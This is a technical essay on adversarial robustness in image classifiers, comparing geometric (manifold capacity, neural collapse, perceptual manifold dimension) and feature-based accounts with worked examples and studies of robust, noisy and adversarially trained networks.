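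The category manifolds came from sets of 50 ImageNet classes, using either all of the roughly 1,000 photographs in each class or only the 10% that AlexNet classified most confidently. Each object manifold came from a single photograph that the researchers shifted or sheared (slanted) by varying amounts, moving the object's corners by up to 16 pixels in a 64-pixel image.

Capacity rose through the layers for both kinds of manifold, with most of the increase in the last layers. At the pixel level, category manifolds were almost as hard to separate as random groups of images. By the last layers, their capacity was about ten times that of random groups. For the most heavily shifted objects, capacity rose nearly a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer. VGG-16, which is deeper and more accurate than AlexNet, reached a higher capacity.

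Two controls indicate that the rise in capacity depends on the network having learned which images belong together. Capacity rose very little in networks with the same design but random weights. When the researchers kept the trained network but assigned photographs to categories at random, capacity stayed at its low starting level in every layer.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the theory directly. They reduced the number of dimensions until only half of the random labellings were separable, then divided the number of objects by the number of dimensions left. The measured capacities agreed well with the predicted ones, even though real networks don't meet all of the theory's assumptions.

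#### What changes inside the network

In AlexNet, the effective dimension of the manifolds for confidently classified photographs fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last one analysed, and their radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Putting these rounded figures into the formula for large manifolds gives a rise in capacity from about 0.019 to 0.128. The lower dimension alone would multiply capacity by 4, and the smaller radius alone by 1.7.

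Cohen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more careful test. They replaced the manifolds with balls that had each layer's actual dimension but kept the radius measured at the pixels. These balls had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. Capacity improved only slightly when the balls had the actual radius but kept the dimension measured at the pixels. So the networks separate categories mainly by making each one vary in fewer directions, though reductions in radius matter more in later layers.

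Dimension rose in some middle layers before falling again. For shifted objects, it dropped sharply in the first layer of filters, which can average out small movements, while for categories the drop took many layers. Tolerating shifts seems much easier for these networks than grouping different pandas together.

Training also made the centres less correlated. The researchers measured this with the average

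$$\rho = \left\langle \frac{|x^{\mu}\cdot x^{\nu}|}{\|x^{\mu}\|\,\|x^{\nu}\|} \right\rangle_{\mu \neq \nu}$$

where $x^{\mu}$ and $x^{\nu}$ are the centres of two different manifolds. The value is 0 if the centres are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. It fell through the layers of trained AlexNet but not, for categories, in the untrained version. When the researchers moved the centres to random positions without changing the manifolds' shapes, capacity rose, especially in the early layers. This confirms that crowding had been holding it down.

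No single operation in the networks improved all three measures. The ReLU step, which sets negative responses to zero, usually reduced radius and correlation but raised dimension. Max pooling, which keeps the largest response in a small neighbourhood, reduced radius and dimension but usually raised correlation. Sequences of filtering, ReLU and pooling consistently reduced correlation and tended to reduce radius and dimension. This resembles the proposal of DiCarlo and colleagues, with filtering and ReLU building selectivity and pooling building tolerance. However, the networks' designers built in these operations, and training only set the weights.

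### What capacity leaves out

Capacity depends on which responses the researcher groups into one manifold. The theory works for any grouping, and *Personalized deep neural networks reveal mechanisms of math learning disabilities in children* applies it to arithmetic, with one manifold for each of 19 possible answers. Capacity also depends on the number of images. A manifold of $M$ unrelated points has capacity $2/M$, so a group of 1,000 random photographs has a tenth of the capacity of a group of 100. Raw capacities are therefore comparable only between manifolds with similar numbers of images, so Cohen and colleagues often report capacity relative to that of random groups.

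Random labels are also unlike most real tasks. A person looking for a cup has to separate one object from everything else, which is often easier than splitting all objects into two random groups. Chung and colleagues found that such uneven labels raise capacity substantially, but only when the manifolds are small enough. Measuring capacity with random labels also penalises useful structure. Placing all dog breeds close together helps a network tell dogs from trucks, but it lowers capacity because half of the random labellings put any given pair of breeds on opposite sides.

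Capacity is highest, at 2, when manifolds have collapsed to points, so the measure doesn't count the information about pose and position that DiCarlo and Cox consider an advantage of IT. It also relies on the assumption that an image always evokes the same response, whereas real neurons' responses vary from one showing to the next. Capacity concerns whether a separating boundary exists, but a brain or a network might not be able to find that boundary from a limited number of examples. Cohen and colleagues expect smaller, lower-dimensional manifolds to make learning from examples easier, but they did not test this.

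Cohen and colleagues measured capacity with no required margin, so two manifolds count as separable even if they almost touch. For robustness, ignoring the width of this gap is the measure's most important omission. The theory can include a margin $\kappa$ by adding it to the ball's own margin, $R\sqrt{D}$, which gives a capacity of $\alpha_0(\kappa + R\sqrt{D})$ in the simple approximation. In the worked example with $R = 0.25$, requiring an extra margin of 1 cuts the number of separable objects from 266 to 102. Even this margin is a distance between responses, so it does not measure how much the image would have to change to cross it.

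A flat boundary also classifies every possible response, including responses unlike those to any familiar object. DiCarlo and Cox judged this a minor problem because neurons have limited firing rates and share many inputs, so a population cannot produce most of the patterns that would be misclassified. That argument does not cover adversarial examples, because they are valid images and the network can produce the responses they evoke.

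Cohen and colleagues measured manifolds made up of network responses to ordinary photographs and to shifted or sheared copies of them. A manifold includes responses to attacked images only if researchers add them, as *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) did to measure capacity under attack. If these responses are left out, a network can have a high capacity even if a tiny change to the pixels moves its response off the manifold and across the decision boundary.

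## Does separability imply robustness?

The geometric account attributes robustness to well-separated object manifolds, but its argument depends on more than separability.

### The argument in steps

In their 2026 paper, Shao and colleagues offer the geometric account as a possible explanation for their results, and leave it to future work to find which geometric changes matter. Their discussion amounts to this argument:

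1. The ventral stream transforms its responses stage by stage until object manifolds become linearly separable.
2. An object manifold contains the responses to all identity-preserving transformations of the object. Once a flat boundary separates the manifolds, no such transformation can move a response across it.
3. An adversarial perturbation also leaves the object the same.
4. A system with separable object manifolds is therefore robust, whichever features it uses.
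5. Optimising separability gives weight to features that differ reliably between objects and stay stable across views, such as coarse shape. Features that vary unpredictably, such as fine texture, lose weight. Feature preferences therefore emerge without anyone selecting them.
6. Neural guidance makes a network's manifolds more separable. This makes the network more robust and, as a by-product, changes the spatial frequencies it relies on.

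The 2026 paper does not state the third step. Shao and colleagues came closer in 2024, when they wrote that a good representation should place images that differ only by minor perturbations close together, or on one continuous manifold. They added that once manifolds are adequately separated, "local smoothness is less critical".

Whether the argument works depends on which images count as views of the object. If the manifold contains only responses to ordinary views, it can be separable while responses to perturbed images fall on the wrong side of the boundary, so the fourth step doesn't follow. If it also contains responses to every small perturbation, the fourth step follows, but the first step becomes a much stronger claim about the brain.

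### Margin and stretch

Let $f(x)$ be the representation of image $x$, and let the margin $\gamma$ be its distance from the nearest decision boundary. Let $L$ be the most that the network can stretch the distance between two images, so that for every pair

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \leq L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. Now suppose that a perturbation $\delta$ changes the class. The new response must lie on the boundary or beyond it, so it is at least $\gamma$ away from the old one. But the network can't have moved the response by more than $L$ times the length of $\delta$. Therefore

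$$\gamma \;\leq\; \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \;\leq\; L\,\|\delta\|_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 \geq \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

No perturbation smaller than $\gamma/L$ can change the class. With a linear readout, the margin of an image from class $y$ with representation $h$ is

$$\gamma = \min_{k\neq y}\; \frac{(w_y-w_k)\cdot h + b_y-b_k}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this bound to calculate a region around each image in which no attack can succeed, and trained networks to enlarge it. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) applies the same idea to $\ell_\infty$ budgets. If no class score can change by more than $K\epsilon$, the correct class's lead over a rival can shrink by at most $2K\epsilon$, because one score may fall while the other rises. A lead of more than $2K\epsilon$ is therefore safe. (The paper prints the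 threshold as $K\epsilon/2$, which is too low.)

Linear separability requires only that $\gamma$ be greater than zero for every view, whereas robustness depends on the ratio of $\gamma$ to $L$. Multiplying all of a network's responses by ten makes every margin ten times wider but also makes $L$ ten times larger, so the network is no more robust. The remark about local smoothness is therefore only partly right, because a wider margin lets a network tolerate more stretching only if the network didn't widen its margins by stretching more.

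The robustness guarantee, $\gamma/L$, can't exceed half the distance between two images on opposite sides of a boundary. If each image has margin $\gamma$, their responses are at least $2\gamma$ apart, so the images are at least $2\gamma/L$ apart. For photographs, this limit is usually well above a common attack budget of 3, since Gaziv and colleagues put the typical $\ell_2$ distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. Some pairs are much closer, but the distances between photographs don't seem to make fragile networks unavoidable.

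A small $\gamma/L$ does not prove that a network is fragile, because the ratio is only a lower bound on robustness. $L$ is also hard to calculate, so engineers usually estimate it by multiplying the maximum stretch of each layer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes this rule and its alternatives. If each of 18 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 1,480, but the network stretches distances that much only if some direction in the input gets the maximum stretch in every layer.

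Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much this matters in a small, ordinarily trained network. The calculated $L$ was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. When they used the steepest slope near each image, the smallest successful perturbation was only about 1.8 times the predicted size. These figures are estimates, since a search can miss the steepest point, but they suggest that margin divided by the steepest nearby slope is a reasonable guide to a network's robustness around a given image.

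### Two maps with the same clean geometry

A small example shows how much separability and robustness can differ. Suppose each input has three coordinates. The first, $x_1$, represents a change of view, such as the object's position, and is independent of the class. Each of the other two determines the class. In the positive class $x_2 = 0.01$ and $x_3 = 0.5$, and in the negative class $x_2 = -0.01$ and $x_3 = -0.5$.

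One network computes $100x_2$ and another computes $2x_3$. Each puts its decision boundary at zero.

| | $100x_2$ | $2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to ordinary inputs | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Margin $\gamma$ | 1 | 1 |
| Stretch $L$ | 100 | 2 |
| Change needed to reach the boundary | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Positive class under perturbations up to 0.02 | −1 to 3 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Negative class under perturbations up to 0.02 | −3 to 1 | −1.04 to −0.96 |

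On ordinary inputs, the two networks have identical geometry. Both ignore $x_1$, so each class collapses to a single point however much the view changes, and the points are equally far apart. Any measure that uses only these responses, including manifold capacity, therefore gives both networks the same score. Yet a perturbation of 0.02 makes the classes overlap in the first network and barely moves them in the second. The second network is also close to the maximum possible robustness of about 0.5, which is half the distance between the classes in the input space.

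Testing at a single attack budget could hide the difference between the two networks, since both are perfectly robust at 0.005 and neither is at 0.6. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) instead assigns each input an "escape energy", the smallest perturbation that takes it to the boundary, and tracks how the share of vulnerable inputs grows with the budget. This share jumps from 0% to 100% at a budget of 0.01 for $100x_2$ and 0.5 for $2x_3$. Huang also distinguishes whether a successful perturbation exists from whether a particular attack can find it.

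### When separability favours the fragile feature

So far the two networks separate the classes equally well, but with some variation within each class, the fragile one separates them better. Suppose that $x_2$ and $x_3$ vary independently around their class averages, with normal distributions and standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.25. The responses of the $100x_2$ network then have a standard deviation of 0.1, so each class centre is ten standard deviations from the boundary. For $2x_3$ the standard deviation is 0.5, so the centres are only two standard deviations away.

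As with the outline and grain scores for cats and dogs, the more accurate feature is the more fragile one. A perturbation of 0.02 cuts the accuracy of $100x_2$ from almost 100% to almost zero, but cuts that of $2x_3$ only from 97.7% to 97.3%. Giving the network both coordinates doesn't make it robust, because the weighted sum that best separates the classes relative to their spread puts 1,250 times as much weight on $x_2$ as on $x_3$. A perturbation of length 0.0104 can then move an average input to the boundary.

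The feature $x_2$ is a problem for the claim that good feature preferences emerge from optimising separability. It differs reliably between the classes and stays the same when the view changes, so it meets both of Shao and colleagues' conditions for a feature to gain weight. But it is also a non-robust feature, of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues found in real photographs.

The account can still hold if natural viewing disturbs the fragile features. Changes of focus or distance, for instance, blur fine detail. Suppose such changes raise the standard deviation of $x_2$ from 0.001 to 0.02. On its own, $x_2$ would then classify only 69% of ordinary inputs correctly. The best weighted sum now relies much more on $x_3$, and moving an average input to the boundary takes a perturbation about 0.16 long, roughly sixteen times as long as before. The classifier became more robust without being trained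 on attacks, because ordinary variation spread the inputs along the direction that an attacker would use.

Optimising separability can produce robustness, but only if the views vary enough in the directions where the features are fragile. Sharp, well-framed photographs may lack that variation, while a person who sees the same cup at arm's length, across a room and out of the corner of an eye probably gets more of it.

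### Collapsed classes in trained networks

Something close to the two-map example happens in real networks. When training continues long after a network classifies all its training images correctly, its responses to the images in each class converge towards a single point, and these points spread out until every pair is equally far apart. Vardan Papyan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse. With ten classes, the angle between any two class centres, measured from their common average, is about 96 degrees, the largest angle all pairs can have at once. The classes are then about as separable as they can be, and some researchers expected this to protect networks from attack.

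Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* by training two standard network designs on CIFAR-10 until the classes collapsed. Random noise hardly disturbed the arrangement. But PGD attacks at 8/255 made the networks misclassify every training image, and usually moved the responses close to the direction of a wrong class's centre, which the paper calls "cluster leaping". For such small perturbations to move responses that far, the networks must have greatly amplified small changes in some input directions.

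Adversarially trained networks also collapsed, but their original and attacked training images gathered around the same centres. Another robust training method, TRADES, penalises a network when its output for an attacked image differs from its output for the original. It produced robust networks with roughly a tenth as much collapse. Tight, evenly spaced classes are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Neural collapse is much weaker on test images, but this doesn't explain why standard networks were vulnerable, since the attacks succeeded on training images, where collapse was strongest.

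The damage seems to build up with depth. Su and colleagues assigned each attacked image to the class with the nearest centre in an early layer of the ordinary networks and got about 40% right, although the full networks got none right. The attacks targeted the full networks, not this simpler classifier, so 40% isn't its robust accuracy. But the result suggests that the perturbations were still fairly small in the early layers and that later layers magnified them.

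### Counting perturbations as views

A defender of the geometric account can reply that these examples leave out part of the manifold. A cup with a faint pattern of noise over it is still a cup, so its response belongs on the cup's manifold as much as the response to a shifted cup does. If $X$ is the set of ordinary views of an object, the full manifold for a budget $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{M}_{\epsilon} = \{\, f(x+\delta) : x \in X,\ \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon \,\}$$

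In the two-map example without noise, the full manifolds for $\epsilon = 0.02$ are the ranges in the last two rows of the table. The manifolds of $100x_2$ overlap between −1 and 1, so they aren't separable. Those of $2x_3$ are separable, so the geometric measure now correctly ranks $2x_3$ as more robust.

The reply is reasonable, since small perturbations do preserve identity, but it makes separability imply robustness by definition. If the network's decision boundary separates the full manifolds, no perturbation within the budget can change the class, which is what robustness means. The feature-based account had the same problem when it defined robust features by their resistance to perturbations.

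It also weakens the support from neuroscience. The evidence that the ventral stream untangles manifolds comes mostly from varying properties such as an object's position and size. A population of IT neurons could tolerate those changes and, on that evidence, still be sensitive to a carefully chosen pattern of faint noise. To support the broader claim, researchers would need to test such patterns on the brain.

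The interesting part of the geometric account is therefore its falsifiable prediction that a system that learns to handle ordinary changes of view will also resist small perturbations it has never encountered.

### On and off the data manifold

Geometry gives a reason to doubt this prediction. Changes of view alter an object's image in perhaps ten independent ways, while an attacker can adjust all 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet-sized image. Ignoring those ten directions around an image does not directly limit how strongly the network responds to changes in the others. These directions differ from image to image, so learning from many images covers more of them, but how much this protects the network is an empirical question.

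Researchers often discuss it in terms of the data manifold, the set of realistic images. Unlike an object manifold, the data manifold lies in image space. An on-manifold perturbation turns one realistic image into another, for example by slanting a letter. An off-manifold perturbation produces an image that would not occur naturally. In the two-map example, changing $x_1$ keeps an input on the data manifold, but changing $x_2$ from 0.01 to −0.01 while $x_3$ stays at 0.5 takes it off, because no real input combines those values.

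In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, slanted, resized and rotated. They attacked networks trained on these letters, then searched for the image on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. This closest image was nearly always the original, so the attacks had left the manifold almost at a right angle.

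There were also adversarial examples on the manifold, though they were harder to find. These were ordinary mistakes on unusual letters. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the networks made fewer errors on new letters, and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. Success rates for attacks not confined to the manifold barely changed, except in networks that had trained on such attacks.

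In this nearly direct test of the prediction, the networks learned to handle shifts, slants and rotations better without becoming harder to attack. The main tests used a large $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, which might hide small improvements, but Stutz and colleagues reached the same conclusion on photographs of faces when they measured the average size of the perturbations instead. The networks were small and the images simple, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from the far richer variation that people experience.

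#### Slow learning off the manifold

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, give a reason why networks might be fragile off the manifold even when a robust solution exists. They use the terms more loosely, calling features on-manifold if they vary a lot across the data and off-manifold if they vary little.

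Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of the animals, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. A beak settles the remaining cases. A classifier that uses both features can put its boundary well clear of both groups, but ordinary training is slow to find it. The loss curves steeply along features that vary a lot, so training has to take small steps to avoid overshooting, and those steps are far too small for the features that vary little. For two simple kinds of linear model, Haldar and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed to learn the off-manifold features grows in proportion to

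$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\parallel}}{\sigma_{\perp}}\right)^{2}$$

where $\sigma_{\parallel}$ and $\sigma_{\perp}$ are the standard deviations of the on-manifold and off-manifold features. If one is 100 times the other, learning takes about 10,000 times as long. Meanwhile the loss may already be close to zero, so training looks finished while the boundary still runs too close to the data.

If this is right, longer training on ordinary images should make networks more robust. An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), reports results of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 4,000 passes through the data kept about 60% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, where ordinary networks usually score zero. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained with a method that adjusts its step size to the curvature in each direction kept about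 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.3. Neither network had trained on attacked images.

These figures need checking with stronger attacks. Training a network long after its loss has reached almost zero tends to make its outputs increasingly extreme, and Croce and Hein showed that extreme outputs can make PGD fail on a network that isn't robust. In Huang's terms, successful perturbations may still exist even though the attack fails to find them. Running AutoAttack, or dividing the outputs by a constant before the attack, would help show whether they do. The gains also disappeared when the networks included batch normalisation, a common step that standardises each unit's responses across a group of images. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different kind of margin that such networks learn.

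The theory also depends on the off-manifold feature having a wide gap between the classes, like the difference between having a beak and not having one. The coordinate $x_2$ in the noisy example also varies little, but its gap is only 0.02. Slow learning would help in that example, because training would pick up $x_3$ first and the classifier would become more fragile as it learned to use $x_2$. More complete learning therefore brings robustness only when the neglected features are hard to change.

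Haldar and colleagues' explanation of adversarial training fits the geometric account well. Adversarial training surrounds each training image with attacked copies in every direction, including directions in which real images hardly vary. This raises $\sigma_{\perp}$, the variation in those directions, and speeds up learning there. It also makes the network treat small perturbations as further views of the same object, as the geometric reply requires.

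### Do the two accounts still compete?

Once the manifold includes small perturbations, the accounts nearly coincide at the final decision. Take two classes, with $y = +1$ for one and $y = -1$ for the other, and treat the network's whole output as one feature, $g(x) = w\cdot f(x) + b$. The decision boundary separates the full manifolds if

$$y\,g(x+\delta) > 0 \quad\text{for every view } x \text{ and every } \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$$

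This is a stricter version of Ilyas and colleagues' condition for a robustly useful feature, which requires the worst value of $y\,g(x+\delta)$ to be positive only on average. A network that meets the stricter condition has both a robust feature and separated manifolds, and neither property explains the other.

If the manifold contains only ordinary views, the two accounts differ, and the two-map example favours the features account. The networks have the same geometry on clean images, but one is fragile because it relies on $x_2$, while the other relies on $x_3$. A geometric theorist can describe this as a difference in $L$, but then the theory has to cover how a network responds to inputs near each image, as well as the shape of its manifolds. The theory of V1 responses that Kong and colleagues tested is broader in this way, because it links the spread of a population's responses to how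 sharply they can change with the image.

The accounts also differ on what would make a network robust. If robustness comes from particular features, copying the brain's arrangement of categories should help only if the network also learns those features. If it comes from the arrangement itself, imposing that arrangement should protect a network without anyone choosing its features, and a preference for useful features should appear afterwards. A fair test of the geometric account has to take the arrangement from responses to ordinary images, because otherwise the training would build in the robustness it is supposed to explain.

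## How do the manifolds of robust and fragile networks differ?

Researchers have compared robust and fragile networks in two spaces. Some measured the object and category manifolds of the geometric account, which are formed by the responses inside a network. Others measured the sets of images that a network confidently assigns to each class. Both approaches link geometry to robustness, but a network's manifolds can be compact in one space and spread out in the other. For example, if a network gives the same response to a million very different images, its responses form a single point while the images are widely scattered.

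### Manifolds built from attacked images

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Joel Dapello, Jenelle Feather and colleagues measured manifold capacity in networks under attack. They compared a ResNet-50 trained normally, one trained adversarially at 4/255, and two VOne models, whose first layer imitates V1. The VOne models are stochastic, meaning they add random noise to their responses to imitate the variability of real neurons. The noise matches primate recordings in one model and is Gaussian in the other.

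Each category manifold consisted of a network's responses to 50 photographs from one ImageNet class, either unaltered or after a PGD attack. The researchers also built "exemplar manifolds", each from 50 perturbed versions of a single photograph, with the size of the perturbations limited. An exemplar manifold shows how a network transforms the small ball of images around one photograph, which measurements on ordinary images don't capture.

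In every network, the capacity of the category manifolds peaked in the last layer before the decision, where it closely tracked accuracy across networks and attack strengths. The researchers combined radius and dimension into a width, $R_M\sqrt{D_M}$, which determines the margin a ball-shaped manifold requires. Attacks widened the category manifolds fastest in the ordinary network, more slowly in the VOne models and most slowly in the adversarially trained network. Attacks also made the manifolds' centres more correlated, which lowers capacity further.

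These results fit the geometric account, but once the manifolds include attacked responses, their separability nearly restates robustness.

### Compact responses and noisy ones

The exemplar manifolds are more informative because they differ between the two kinds of robust network. At a budget of 8/255, their width stayed roughly stable across the layers of the adversarially trained network. In the VOne models they widened, as they did in the ordinary network, and the manifolds of different photographs became badly tangled at the noise layer.

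Much of this width comes from noise, not from the attack. Without noise, a network gives the same response every time it processes the same image, so the exemplar manifold of an unaltered photograph is a point and has the maximum capacity of 2. With noise, even an unaltered photograph evokes a cloud of responses. The capacities of these clouds were:

| Network | At the noise layer | In the last layer before the decision |
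|---|---|---|
| Any network without noise | 2 | 2 |
| VOne with noise matched to neurons | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| VOne with Gaussian noise | 0.27 | 1.01 |

The later layers recover much of the separability that the noise removes. Relative to their capacity for unaltered photographs, the VOne models' capacity hardly changed under weak attacks, while the ordinary network's capacity dropped. Weak attacks moved the VOne models' responses no further than the noise already did.

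A simple calculation shows how this can protect a network. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every unit and an attack shifts the average response by a distance $s$. Given one response, and with both images equally likely, even an ideal observer can tell whether it came from the original or the attacked image with a probability of only

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of the value. If $s$ is half of $\sigma$, the observer is right 60% of the time, little better than guessing. If $s$ is four times $\sigma$, the figure is 98%. Noise can therefore hide small attacks but not large ones. Dapello and colleagues checked this by training linear classifiers to tell the two kinds of response apart, and the weaker the attack, the less well they did.

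Training with noise also forces the later layers to classify the whole cloud correctly, which requires a margin. But too much noise makes the clouds of different categories overlap. In a smaller CIFAR-10 network, increasing the Gaussian noise steadily widened the category manifolds and reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level.

### The same comparison in hearing

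The adversarially trained ImageNet network was more robust than the VOne models, so its different geometry might just reflect its greater robustness. The researchers' experiments with speech help rule this out. They trained networks to identify which of 793 words occurs in the middle of a two-second recording. Each network began with a simulation of the inner ear, and some networks added Gaussian noise to the simulation's output. At the best noise level, the noisy network was only slightly less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained one, but its exemplar manifolds had a much lower capacity in the late layers.

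The researchers then switched off the noise after training. The network lost some of its robustness but was still much harder to attack than an ordinary one, and its exemplar manifolds now resembled those of the adversarially trained network. Training with noise apparently makes a network's responses more compact, while noise during use adds protection but spreads the responses out again.

This is evidence against the idea that a more robust network always has a more compact manifold around each image. Keeping category manifolds separate under attack is nearly the same thing as being robust, so it would be a weak defense of the idea to say that both kinds of network do this. The comparison may also matter for the brain, whose neurons are noisy too. Widely scattered responses in a recording would not by themselves show that the brain is fragile.

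However, the attacks used to build the noisy networks' manifolds may have been too weak. An attacker should average the gradient over many samples of the noise, which Dapello and colleagues did when they measured accuracy but not when they built the manifolds. Random perturbations, identical for every network, gave largely the same differences in geometry, so those differences do not depend on the attack. The robustness of the VOne models is less certain, because Hoak and colleagues could not run AutoAttack on them.

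### Images that a network is sure about

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues moved the question to image space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as the set of all images that it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in an image. This set lies in image space, unlike an object manifold, and contains every image that passes the threshold, including any that a person would see only as static.

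To sample the set, the researchers start from an image of pure random noise and change its pixels to raise the network's confidence in the chosen class:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\nabla_x \ln p(c \mid x^{t})\big)$$

Clipping keeps every value between 0 and 1, and the ascent stops once the confidence passes 90%. The procedure resembles a targeted PGD attack, except that it starts from noise instead of a photograph and doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. The researchers collected up to a million such samples per class and estimated their dimension in two ways.

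The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th independent direction, then

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Two directions with equal variance give a value of 2, but variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.22, because one direction dominates.

The two-nearest-neighbour method (2NN) estimates dimension at a smaller scale. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. On a $d$-dimensional set, the median of this ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.07 in 10 dimensions and 1.001 in 500. In high dimensions, the method needs far more samples than anyone can collect and underestimates the dimension, so its large estimates are lower bounds.

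The estimates for networks without adversarial training were far higher than those for photographs of the same categories:

| Network and images | Values per image | Photographs (ratio / 2NN) | Network (ratio / 2NN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 / 20 | 3,060 / at least 500 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | 20 / not measured | over 130,000 / not measured |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | 20 / 45 | over 135,000 / at least 3,450 |

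CLIP has no fixed classes, so the researchers used its score for how well an image matches a caption. They required a score of 0.6, but photographs score only about 0.3 for simple captions, so this set excludes typical photographs of what the caption describes. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as a meaningful one.

Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They hypothesize that each class's perceptual manifold fills so much of image space that every photograph lies close to the manifolds of all classes. An attacker would then need only a small change to move a photograph onto another class's manifold.

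### Dimension and distance in a simple model

They support this with a model that replaces the perceptual manifold with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, centred at a random point in image space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid has two parts. Each coordinate of the difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6. In the $D-d$ directions that the ellipsoid doesn't occupy, nothing reduces this difference, so they contribute $(D-d)/6$. In the other $d$ directions, the image is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid's effective radius $R$ covers part or all of that distance:

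$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

The researchers drew the ellipsoid's radii from between 6 and 30, which makes $R$ about 19.3. The formula then gives these distances for CIFAR-10 images. The last row uses a much smaller ellipsoid for comparison:

| Dimension $d$ | Effective radius $R$ | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
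| 20 | 19.3 | 509 |
| 250 | 19.3 | 470 |
| 3,072 | 19.3 | 11 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 468 |

When the radii are large, a full-dimensional ellipsoid is much closer to a random image than a low-dimensional ellipsoid is. (The formula, which treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, gives 11, while the researchers' simulation gives about 50.) But a small full-dimensional ellipsoid is about as far away as a large one with 250 dimensions. The model therefore shows that a set with many dimensions is close to everything if it is also large, but many dimensions alone are not enough.

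The simulated distances are also too large to explain real attacks. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image limits the squared $\ell_2$ length of a perturbation to about 3, compared with 50 in the simulation.

High dimension doesn't guarantee a large volume either. A cube that covers 90% of the range of every pixel value has all 3,072 dimensions but fills less than one part in $10^{140}$ of image space. The perceptual manifolds of different classes also can't overlap, since no image can get more than 90% confidence for two classes at once, so the manifolds of ten classes can fill at most a tenth of the space each, on average.

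### The test across 18 networks

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have perceptual manifolds that are lower-dimensional and further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. As predicted, dimension fell with robust accuracy, while the squared distance from random noise to the perceptual manifold rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. Dimension also fell with robustness among ImageNet networks.

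Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a 2NN dimension of about 150, compared with about 10 and 24 for photographs. Most of their samples still looked like noise, and the recognisable ones came from the classes with the lowest dimensions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, for example, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

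Robustness and manifold dimension are less closely related than the averages suggest. A network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The frog figure is close to that of the completely fragile network, so a network can be substantially robust without a drastic fall in dimension for every class.

Differences in confidence may also explain part of the trend. Robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident about test images that they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. The 90% threshold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs for a robust network but few for a standard one. Multiplying a network's raw outputs by a constant above 1 would raise its confidence and enlarge its perceptual manifolds without changing its decisions or robustness. A fairer comparison would adjust the threshold to each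 network's usual confidence.

### Does high dimension cause fragility?

Strictly speaking, every non-empty machine perceptual manifold in CIFAR-10 has all 3,072 dimensions, whether the network is robust or not. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so an image above the confidence threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction.

The same is true of human perception, because people still recognise a cat under faint noise of any pattern. The figures of 10 to 20 are for collections of natural photographs, which are only a small part of what people can recognise. The table therefore compares everything a network accepts with a small selection of what people accept.

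The networks differ in the shape of their samples, which depends on how the researchers drew them. The samples started as random noise. A million images of pure noise would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063, and the fragile network's samples have 3,060. We should expect such a close match if the ascent reached 90% confidence after changing each image only slightly. If every ascent had started from nearly the same grey image, the samples would probably have varied much less and given a far lower estimate for the same network.

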